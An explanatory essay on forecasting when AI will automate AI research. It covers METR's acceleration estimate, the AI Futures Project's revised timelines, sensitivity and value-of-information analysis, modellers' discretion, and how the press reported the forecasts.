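Less than three months after the August revision, METR published its estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the speed-up that the AI Futures Project had considered very unlikely. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to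 3 times into 1.2 to 2.4 times.

Other forecasts would have missed it too. With middle values for all inputs, Kwa's model predicts that AI can do about 55% of research tasks in November 2026 and speeds up software research by only about 1.2x. A speed-up of 1.7x would require about 92% automation, or 78% if labour has the largest effect he allows. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

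Lifland and colleagues responded with several forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
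| Extrapolate how much research speeds up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent checks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

The last method keeps the August model and discards every run that doesn't match the new estimate. Most of the remaining runs already have AI with the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and research then accelerates further, so the date is only three months away. The forecasters also tried keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.2x in May. This gave later dates, because most runs that reach 1.7x in November are rising faster than that.

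Conditioning on exactly 1.7x treats a very uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.2x in 70% of a model's runs, 1.4x in 26% and 1.7x in 4%. With a measurement about as uncertain as METR's, a reading of 1.7x might be 70% as likely when the truth is 1.4x as when it is 1.7x, and 30% as likely when the truth is 1.2x. Weighting the runs accordingly gives probabilities of 49% for 1.2x, 42% for 1.4x and 9% for 1.7x. A filter that kept only the 1.7x runs would discard runs with 91% of the probability, and the discarded runs would generally have later dates.

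The forecasters could reply that the low 4% figure is also evidence against the model. If the model's equations or inputs made large speed-ups look too unlikely, the 4% was too low, and weighting by it would repeat the mistake. They considered several explanations for the failure but reached no strong conclusion. Until they find the cause, the filtered model is a poor guide to exact dates, because different causes could imply different futures.

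Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests one such cause. He largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but now thinks more computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7x, and the filter selects runs with too much automation. He also argues that METR's evidence doesn't bear on the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field. In the AI Futures Model, that step is mostly more AI research. People with longer timelines often expect it to be slow because AI would need data from fields where experience is hard to collect. This objection seems right, and it applies to the part of the model its builders already trust least.

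Outsiders can't settle how large AI's contribution is. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish described as proprietary. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at publicly released systems could still argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The case for a steady acceleration depends on including systems Anthropic used internally. Naam finds, by contrast, that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

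The AI Futures Project's forecasters nevertheless moved their forecasts much earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from around 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now consider one likely in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are treating a serious possibility as the expected outcome.

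### Agent-based models of competing developers

The feedback models above cover either one company or the whole field, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they can. Whether they do depends partly on their rivals. Kokotajlo expects the leading company to have a smaller lead than in the AI 2027 scenario, which would give rivals more influence over its choices.

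An agent-based model represents each developer or state separately. The modeller gives each one a rule for choosing its actions and lets them interact many times. These interactions produce the overall result, which can be one that no developer or state was aiming for.

A small invented example has 1,000 AI developers, each of which is either careful or fast. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Pair the developers at random, and let each pair race for a prize worth 100.
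2. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. A fast developer beats a careful one unless it has an accident, in which case the careful one wins.
3. If both are fast and neither has an accident, each has an even chance. If one has an accident, the other wins, and if both do, nobody wins.
4. After many races, let some developers compare their average winnings with those of another developer and copy its approach if it earned more.

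Two careful developers win 50 each on average. The other results depend on the chance of an accident.

| Chance that a fast developer has an accident | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Fast against fast | Long-run share of fast developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 30 | 45.5 | 100% |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 42 | 100% |
| 45% | 55 | 45 | 39.9 | 49% |
| 55% | 45 | 55 | 34.9 | 0% |

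At a 30% chance of an accident, fast developers earn more than careful ones whether their rivals are fast or careful, so all developers become fast. Average winnings are then 45.5, compared with 50 if everyone were careful, and at least one developer has an accident in 51% of races. Any developer that slowed down alone would earn less, but a fine of more than 67 for each accident would make everyone careful.

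Calibrating the model, which means choosing inputs so that it matches the real world, is difficult because there is no record of AI races from which to estimate the chance of an accident. Yet moving that chance from 40% to 55% changes the outcome from all fast developers to all careful ones. A Monte Carlo version doesn't solve this, because its results merely reflect the range the modeller chose for the chance of an accident. If every value from 20% to 60% is equally likely, 54% of runs end with only fast developers, 21% with a mixture and 25% with only careful ones.

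The rules are also hard to test. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI systems, they differ greatly in resources, and they may have only one chance to learn from a serious accident. A simulation in which 1,000 equal developers go through hundreds of races and copy whatever worked may describe these companies badly.

Changing one rule can reverse a conclusion. In the example, a careful developer benefits from a rival's accident. If an accident instead ruined the prize for everyone, a careful developer would win nothing against a fast one, so a developer facing fast rivals would do better by being fast too, however high the risk. With a 60% chance of an accident, all developers would become fast if more than about 56% started that way, and all would become careful if fewer did. A temporary agreement that brought the share of fast developers below that level would therefore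 have a lasting effect without further enforcement.

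## Sensitivity analysis and the value of further information

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. It is a systematic way to find the inputs that have large effects. In the simulated race between AI developers, for example, raising the chance of an accident from 40% to 55% made every developer switch from fast to careful development.

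### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method moves one input at a time to each end of its range while keeping the others at their best guesses. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. The chart for the toy model has two bars.

| Input | Result at the low end | Result at the high end | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2.5 to 10 months | 18 months | 71 months | 53 months |
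| Threshold, 40 to 4,000 hours | 19 months | 52 months | 33 months |

This method takes only five runs, but it can't show what happens when both inputs change. Starting from 35 months, the slow doubling time adds 35 and the high threshold adds 17, so a reader of the chart might expect 87 months from both. The model gives 104, because the extra doublings are also slow. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another.

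One-at-a-time tests can also miss an input's effect completely. Suppose the milestone also requires a new data centre, which will take between 10 and 30 months to build, with a best guess of 20. At the toy model's best guesses, the time horizon reaches the threshold after 35 months, so the data centre is always ready first. Varying its build time therefore has no effect, and its bar has no length. But in about 40% of the Monte Carlo runs, the horizon reaches the threshold within 30 months, so a late data centre can delay the milestone.

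A modeller can look for interactions in a scatter plot of existing Monte Carlo runs, with the input on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical. For the toy model's doubling time, the dots rise to the right and fan out. When each doubling takes 2.5 months, 90% of results fall between 9 and 26 months. When each takes 10 months, 90% fall between 37 and 104 months.

### Dividing up the variance

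Sobol indices put numbers on these patterns by dividing the variance of the output among the inputs. To find the index for the doubling time, the modeller proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the doubling time at one value, run the model with many different thresholds, and record the average result.
2. Repeat this for many doubling times drawn from their distribution.
3. Calculate the variance of the averages and divide it by the variance of all the results.

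The toy model is simple enough that this needs no simulation. If the doubling time is fixed at T, the average result is 7.06 × T, because the average number of doublings is 7.06. The standard deviation is 2.41 months for the doubling time and 2.02 for the number of doublings.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.06² × 2.41² | 289 | 67% |
| Number of doublings | 5.46² × 2.02² | 122 | 28% |
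| Interaction | 2.41² × 2.02² | 24 | 5% |

Learning the true doubling time would reduce the forecast's variance by 67% on average. An input's total index adds its interactions with other inputs to its own share of the variance. The total indices are 72% for the doubling time and 33% for the number of doublings, and they add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between the two inputs. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), total indices are suited to identifying unimportant inputs, which the modeller can fix at a single value.

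The method can need a lot of computing. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) gives a figure of around 10,000 runs to estimate one input's index to within 10%, which would mean 330,000 runs for a model with 33 inputs. A slow model may need an emulator, a quick statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested an emulator on a ten-input model of how metals deform. The emulator, built from 1,000 runs, gave about the same indices as two million runs of the model itself.

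Sobol indices also assume independent inputs. If the doubling time and the number of doublings have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the same procedure gives 85% and 58%, which add up to more than 100% because each input now carries information about the other. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend Shapley values for correlated inputs. In game theory, these divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds to every possible smaller team. Shapley values always add up to 100%, and here they are 63% for the doubling time and 37% for the number of doublings.

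These measures all depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If new data narrowed the range for the doubling time to between 4 and 6.25 months, its share of the variance would drop from 67% to 18%, and the share due to the number of doublings would rise to 80%. An overconfident range therefore makes an input look unimportant, so nobody may bother to check it.

### The sensitivities of AI models

The AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to one input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and a lower value gives superexponential growth. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that changing this input alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

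The size of the effect depends on the other inputs, and a single bar on a tornado chart would not show this dependence. The AI Futures Project reports that, with Kokotajlo's settings, switching to exponential growth delays the milestone by five years, to 2034, but that most of the delay disappears with the four-month doubling time he also tried.

Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this input precisely, which is one reason he left them out of his own model. He expected direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work to give much narrower ranges, but in August 2026 plausible estimates of coding uplift still ranged from 1.2x to 4x.

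Kwa tested his own model by fixing one input at a time, drawing the others at random, and plotting the median date for 99% automation. This avoids the data-centre problem because it tests each input against many combinations of the rest. The two inputs that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly better software turns into automation. Setting the first to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median date of 2034. The second delays the median to 2036 only if it is above 3.6. At 3.6, software must become 37 times as efficient to raise automation from 50% to 73%. If the second input's distribution peaks in the middle of its range, about a tenth of his draws are above 3.6.

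Labour's share of research had little effect, which Kwa thought might surprise people. Labour and computing power both grow quickly in his model, so their relative weights matter little. If he had assumed that computing power would stop growing, the share could have mattered a lot.

Few AI models have had a more thorough analysis than Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* runs a 10,000-run Monte Carlo analysis of the model and ranks its inputs by importance, but calls the sensitivity analysis behind the ranking "superficial".

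### How modelling choices change the measured horizon

The measurements that go into a timelines model also depend on assumptions. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) re-analysed its data in different ways after finding a mistake in its method. A term in the calculation had penalised steep success curves, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

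| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for every AI system | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Same slope, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 51 minutes |
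| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because better performance on easy tasks lowers the estimated horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope gentler. The gentler slope raises both the estimated chance of success on very long tasks and the 50% horizon. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours with which to correct the curve at that end.

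The estimate is 40% lower for private tasks almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If they are, the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Task lengths are uncertain because they come from one or a few people's times, or from a researcher's guess. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of guesses are within a factor of 4. To correct for this, it added random errors to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR warns that the true reduction in the horizon could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

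These adjustments interact. Using the same slope lowers the horizon by about 30% and correcting the task lengths lowers it by 36%, so someone who tested them separately might expect about 5 hours 20 minutes from both. Applying both gives 7 hours 51 minutes, because the two changes partly fix the same problem.

METR concludes that reasonable choices mostly keep its estimates within the published margin of error, often a factor of 2 in each direction, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. But an error in the newest measurement can affect a forecast more than its size suggests, because it also changes the estimated trend. Suppose the best system's time horizon was 3 hours six months ago and METR now measures 12. The horizon is then doubling every 3 months and will reach a threshold of 400 hours in 15 months. If the new figure should be 7 hours 38 minutes and the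 old one is right, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months and the threshold is 25 months away. About 2 of the extra 10 months come from the lower starting point, and the rest come from the slower trend.

### Missing mechanisms

Varying a model's inputs shows only the futures its equations allow. No setting of Kwa's eight inputs can reproduce the 21-year effect he found in the AI Futures Model, because his equations leave out superexponential growth in time horizons. The toy model would pass every test above even though it leaves out AI's help with research.

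For METR's original forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* made 10,000 random changes to the data for each of several sources of error, such as the choice of tasks and the noise in human times. The overall 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. According to a caption in the paper, most of the forecasters' uncertainty came from two things the analysis left out: future changes in the trend and whether the results apply to real work.

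Analysts can test some alternative structures, for example by choosing each run's equations at random. If half the toy model's runs use exponential growth and half use the superexponential curve with an α of 0.1, the choice of curve accounts for about 8% of the variance. That share rises to about 24% if the median threshold is ten working years instead of 400 hours, because the curves have longer to diverge. This method covers only the curves that the modeller thought of.

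Another way is to check which structure best predicts data the analyst has set aside. METR did this for its success curves by removing one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results from the rest. The version with the same slope for every AI system predicted best. Such a test can rule out a poor description of today's systems, but no such data exist for horizons of a year. Analysts can also compare a model with one that has different equations, or look for an input that ought to matter and doesn't, as in the test of AI 2027's starting horizon that titotal publicised.

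### What information is worth

An input can dominate a forecast without affecting any decision. The expected value of perfect information measures how much someone would gain by learning the truth before choosing:

value of perfect information = average payoff if they learn all the inputs first − payoff of the best choice now

For a single input, the calculation is the same except that they learn only that input and still have to average over the others.

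Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects to protect people from an AI accident. A quick project would save 40% of those at risk. A thorough one would save all of them, but only if AI takes longer than 34 months to reach the toy model's threshold, which has a 50% chance of happening. The number of people at risk doesn't depend on the timing, and has a 90% chance of being 1,000 and a 10% chance of being 991,000, for an average of 100,000.

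| What the funder knows | Choice | Expected lives saved | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Thorough | 50,000 | – |
| The timing | Quick if early, thorough if late | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| The number at risk | Thorough either way | 50,000 | 0 |
| Both | Quick if early, thorough if late | 70,000 | 20,000 |

Learning the number at risk has no value because the thorough project saves 50% of people on average and the quick one 40%, whatever the number is. Yet in a variance analysis of the thorough project, the number at risk alone accounts for 47% of the variance, the timing alone for only 5%, and their interaction for the rest. A funder who chose research topics by Sobol index would wrongly study the number at risk instead of the timing.

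The answer depends on the funder's other options. If the funder could instead spend the money on something certain to save 5,000 lives, that would be the better choice when only 1,000 people are at risk. Learning the number at risk would then be worth about 4,000 lives.

Real studies are also imperfect. If a forecast of whether AI will be early or late is right 70% of the time, it is worth 5,000 lives instead of 20,000. If it is right 60% of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because even after a forecast of "early" the thorough project is at least as good as the quick one.

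### Setting research priorities

AI forecasters have used sensitivity results informally to decide what to measure. After his analysis, Kwa listed studies that would reduce the uncertainty in his inputs. To find out how much of AI research AI can already do, he suggested randomised trials, surveys of company staff, and transcripts of people using coding agents. To estimate how quickly automation rises with capability, he suggested repeating the trials over time and giving older AI systems the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

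To address the shortage of long tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the margin of error from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks under timed conditions. METR later found that guessed lengths are noisier than measured ones, so timing people on the other 26 is an obvious next step.

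In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed what would change his forecast. Most of all, he wanted reliable data on coding uplift, and he planned to redo his inputs, and perhaps the whole model, once he had a trend. He would also treat fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for longer ones. For takeoff, he expected to learn more from rethinking the equations than from new data on the inputs, because he thought disputes about how to build the model mattered more.

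These lists rank information by how much it would change a forecast. Calculating the value of information also requires a decision that the information could change. For the funder choosing between the quick and thorough projects, a study that moved the expected date from 2045 to 2049 would have no value, because the thorough project would be ready long before either date.

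## Modellers' discretion and false precision

A sensitivity analysis tests a finished model, after the modeller has chosen a milestone, a stretch of past data, a curve, a range for each input and which causes to leave out, and has decided when to stop revising. Two careful people can make these choices differently and forecast dates that are years apart.

### How the choices add up

Changing only the definition of the milestone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could do every human occupation, though a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

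The toy model has two options each for the threshold, the doubling time and the curve, so it can produce eight forecasts. A doubling time of 4 months is close to the recent trend, and 7 months is the trend since 2019.

| Threshold | Doubling time | Months to threshold, exponential | Months to threshold, superexponential (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 4 months | 23 | 18 |
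| One month of work (167 hours) | 7 months | 41 | 32 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 4 months | 38 | 25 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 7 months | 66 | 44 |

A modeller could defend any of these. Someone who already expects the milestone in about two years can get that answer by combining either the low threshold with exponential growth or the high threshold with superexponential growth.

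The decision to stop revising matters because people look hardest for mistakes when a result surprises them. Suppose a modeller expects 35 months and a correct program would give 44, but a bug takes off nine. The result matches the modeller's expectation, so the bug stays. AI 2027's program had an error of about this size in its research speed-up, which went unnoticed until an outsider's test exposed it.

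Forecasters also adjust the results after running the model. In December 2025, Lifland moved the 90th percentile of his Automated Coder forecast from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026, Halstead cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, because 70% felt too confident.

### Many analysts, one data set

Social scientists have measured the effect of such choices by giving many teams the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Their estimates of the odds ratio (the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players divided by the odds for light-skinned players) ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically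 significant effect and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, so the teams disagreed more about the size of the effect than its direction.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger project, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Borjas and Breznau count 1,253 statistical models from this project, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive (*Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*). Brain imaging has the same problem. In a study described in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, 70 teams tested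 nine hypotheses on one data set, and no two prepared the data in the same way.

Critics argue that part of the spread comes from vague questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the immigration teams could choose from two measures of immigration and six of policy support, including jobs, pensions and housing, so they were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and found that results vary much less once the question is precise.

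This criticism applies to AI forecasts too, since some of the disagreement about dates is about milestones. But a precise milestone would remove less of the disagreement than a precise question would have among the red-card teams. Those teams had a fixed data set and a question about the past, whereas an AI modeller also chooses the data and has to guess some inputs with no data at all. AI modellers do at least publish ranges for many of their guesses, while a regression's margin of error doesn't cover the analyst's choice of method.

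*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* compares many-analyst studies to exercises in hydrology and climate science in which several groups run their own models on the same problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts are a small-scale equivalent for AI, since the two use the same equations and much of the same evidence. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. This four-year gap probably understates the effect of discretion, because they work together and read the same arguments.

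### Motivated choice

Modellers' choices may also favour what they already believe. Many-analyst studies offer only weak evidence of this. Silberzahn and colleagues found that prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences between teams. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 158 of the immigration researchers, who had stated their views on immigration policy before seeing the data. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects than teams that opposed it. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* traces the association to a coding error and identifies four teams whose data contradict it. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* concludes that such bias may exist but this study did not document it.

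In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted that they might be biased, but said they had mostly avoided seeing results while choosing inputs. This precaution is weaker for a formula as simple as the uplift model. Its answer is a handful of doublings at a few months each, so an experienced forecaster can roughly estimate the result without calculating it.

Kokotajlo's choice of doubling time shows how hard bias is to detect. The 3.5 months implied by Anthropic's surveys would have put the Automated Coder in about November 2027. He chose 5 months, which brought the result closer to his April median of mid-2028. But he was also deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, and bias and reasonable deference would have produced the same number.

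Some of the group's record is evidence against the idea that it chose assumptions to get the results it wanted. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. The new model gave longer timelines, and he mostly went with its results. The group published that model even though it made the AI 2027 scenario look too early.

Other people have influenced Lifland's forecasts. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were biased or selected towards them. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, but a forecaster can't easily tell how much of a change like this comes from the arguments and how much from being around people who believe them.

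AI 2027 also shows that a model can be built after the date it seems to support has been chosen. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The timelines model came late in the project, when moving the scenario by a year would have taken a lot of work. The model mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. Readers who found it among the scenario's supplements could easily have assumed that the team calculated 2027 first and then wrote the story.

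### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his date for the Automated Coder because the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods agreed. He described the results as independent and said he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied.

The three methods differ only in how they estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that capability, using the same projections for computing power, staff and research. If companies get fewer chips than projected, all three dates will still agree but will be too early.

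If the three dates share an error with a standard deviation of 24 months, and each also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 12 months, the typical error of their average is √(24² + 12²/3) ≈ 25 months. Even if close agreement proved that the separate errors were zero, the typical error would fall only to 24 months. If the shared error were 12 months and the separate errors 24, it would fall from 18 months to 12. The value of agreement therefore depends on how much of the error is shared, which readers can't infer from the agreement itself.

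The shared error grows when one person chooses the inputs, because someone who expects AI soon may set all three requirements low. The revenue method also leaves room for judgment. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. That choice is sensible, but it lengthens the forecast. A hundredfold increase takes 24 months at tenfold growth and 31 at sixfold.

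The agreement still supports slightly more confidence in the capability estimate, but not in the projections that turn it into a date. METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts are different kinds of data, and a large mistake about one of them would probably have made its date stand out.

### Ways to limit discretion

A modeller can preregister the inputs by publishing them, with reasons, before running the model. The modeller then has to explain any later change, and can log how far it moved the forecast date. Preregistration would have shown whether Kokotajlo settled on 5 months before he saw any results. It can't stop a modeller from anticipating the answer or make a bad guess more accurate.

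Independent modellers can test more of a model's assumptions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead currently each set inputs for all three methods, and dividing the methods among them would be an easy first step. Checking the shared equations would require a separate group with its own model.

Adversarial review has the best record of finding plain errors. It exposed the faulty speed-up in AI 2027's program and the coding error in the study of immigration researchers, both after publication. Paying critics to examine a model before its release would catch such errors before the press reports the results. Critics are less useful for judging guesses about the future, because nobody knows the right answers yet.

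### How a forecast became a retreat

A single published date can leave out most of a forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the distribution Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for the arrival of AI that matches top experts. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The next US presidential term, from 2029 to 2033, has only 35% of the probability, although it includes the median. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean three to five.

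The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote at its launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* saying that their medians had been later than 2027.

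A detailed story tends towards early dates because unexpected delays are hard to write in. Lifland described a related problem in the AXRP interview. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. A story made up of the most likely outcome for each month would leave out all such events.

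In January 2026, after the group released its new model, several publications reported that it had pushed back its forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described an expert who had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the forecasters as "backpedaling" and put superintelligence closer to 2034. The size of the change depends on which figures a reader compares. Where the forecasters gave only a year for a median, the table uses the middle of that year.

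| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for the same milestone | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| AI 2027's scenario against eWeek's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

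The reports were right that the forecasts had moved later. But the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several outlets that compared the old mode with the new model's output at median inputs, which can differ from the median of the simulations. For example, when a fifth of the toy model's runs never reach the threshold, the simulated median is about 40 months, but a single calculation with median inputs still gives 35.

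Some outlets also attributed the new dates to Kokotajlo, although the model's website showed results for Lifland's inputs. The group accepts part of the blame because it did not report its old medians or new mode prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group contacted every publication, and the only one that replied denied that its article was wrong.

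### What could happen and what will

In August 2026, the group resolved another ambiguity by announcing that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, such as government intervention, but the forecasters had hardly considered such delays, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

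The announcement changed what the forecasts mean without requiring any new dates. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 at full speed, and governments or companies have a 30% chance of delaying it beyond then, the overall chance is 35%. In the toy model, a 30% chance of a long halt moves the median from 34 months to about 46. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists confusing "could" with "will" as a common forecasting mistake. The full-speed forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, because it describes what would happen otherwise, but someone planning a career or a budget needs the forecast that accounts for possible delays.

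### Precision and ranges

A median such as "December 2030" looks too exact beside an interval of more than twenty years, and rounding it to 2031 would lose almost nothing. Rounding probabilities is riskier. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasters' probabilities on geopolitical questions made them less accurate, so the extra digits contained information. Small differences can also decide whether a project is worth funding. If a safety programme lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, rounding to whole percentages hides its benefit.

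Friedman's result comes from questions whose answers forecasters could soon learn, and it may not hold for AI milestones decades away. It does suggest that modellers should not round until they present their results. An exact median does no harm if the range appears next to it.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how readers respond to uncertainty about figures such as unemployment and migration. Readers who saw a numerical range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, while verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. This offers some reassurance to forecasters who worry that a wide range will make them look ignorant. However, the ranges tested were much narrower than those in AI forecasts, and readers who trust a range may still not plan for all of it.

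Ord warns that an official who hears a wide range may pick the date that suits them. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This wording leaves out the shape of the distribution but makes both early and late arrival hard to ignore.

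## Testing AI models against what happened

By late 2026, people could compare parts of the 2025 forecasts with events. Scoring a live forecast is the strictest of four kinds of test, because nobody knew the outcome when the modeller made the prediction. Checking the code shows only whether a program calculates what its builders intended. Fitting past data shows whether the equations can reproduce that data. Predicting held-out data shows whether the fit extends to data not used to produce it, as when METR removed one family of tasks and predicted the results from the others.

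A good fit is weak evidence when a model has many adjustable parameters. titotal counted nine in the full equation behind AI 2027's simpler method, while METR's chart had only 11 data points. The forecasters had set the parameters mostly by judgment, and the median superexponential curve still did not match the earlier measurements. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland's exponential curve looked as if AI progress would stop for about two years and then resume.

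### What one arrival date can show

The toy model's 90% interval runs from 14 to 78 months, so almost any date in the next six years would be consistent with it. Suppose a rival model doubles all of these times, so its median is 68 months instead of 34. If AI reaches the threshold after 34 months, that date was only about two and a half times as likely under the first model as under the rival. After almost three years of waiting, someone who had started with equal odds on the two models would give the first a probability of about 71%.

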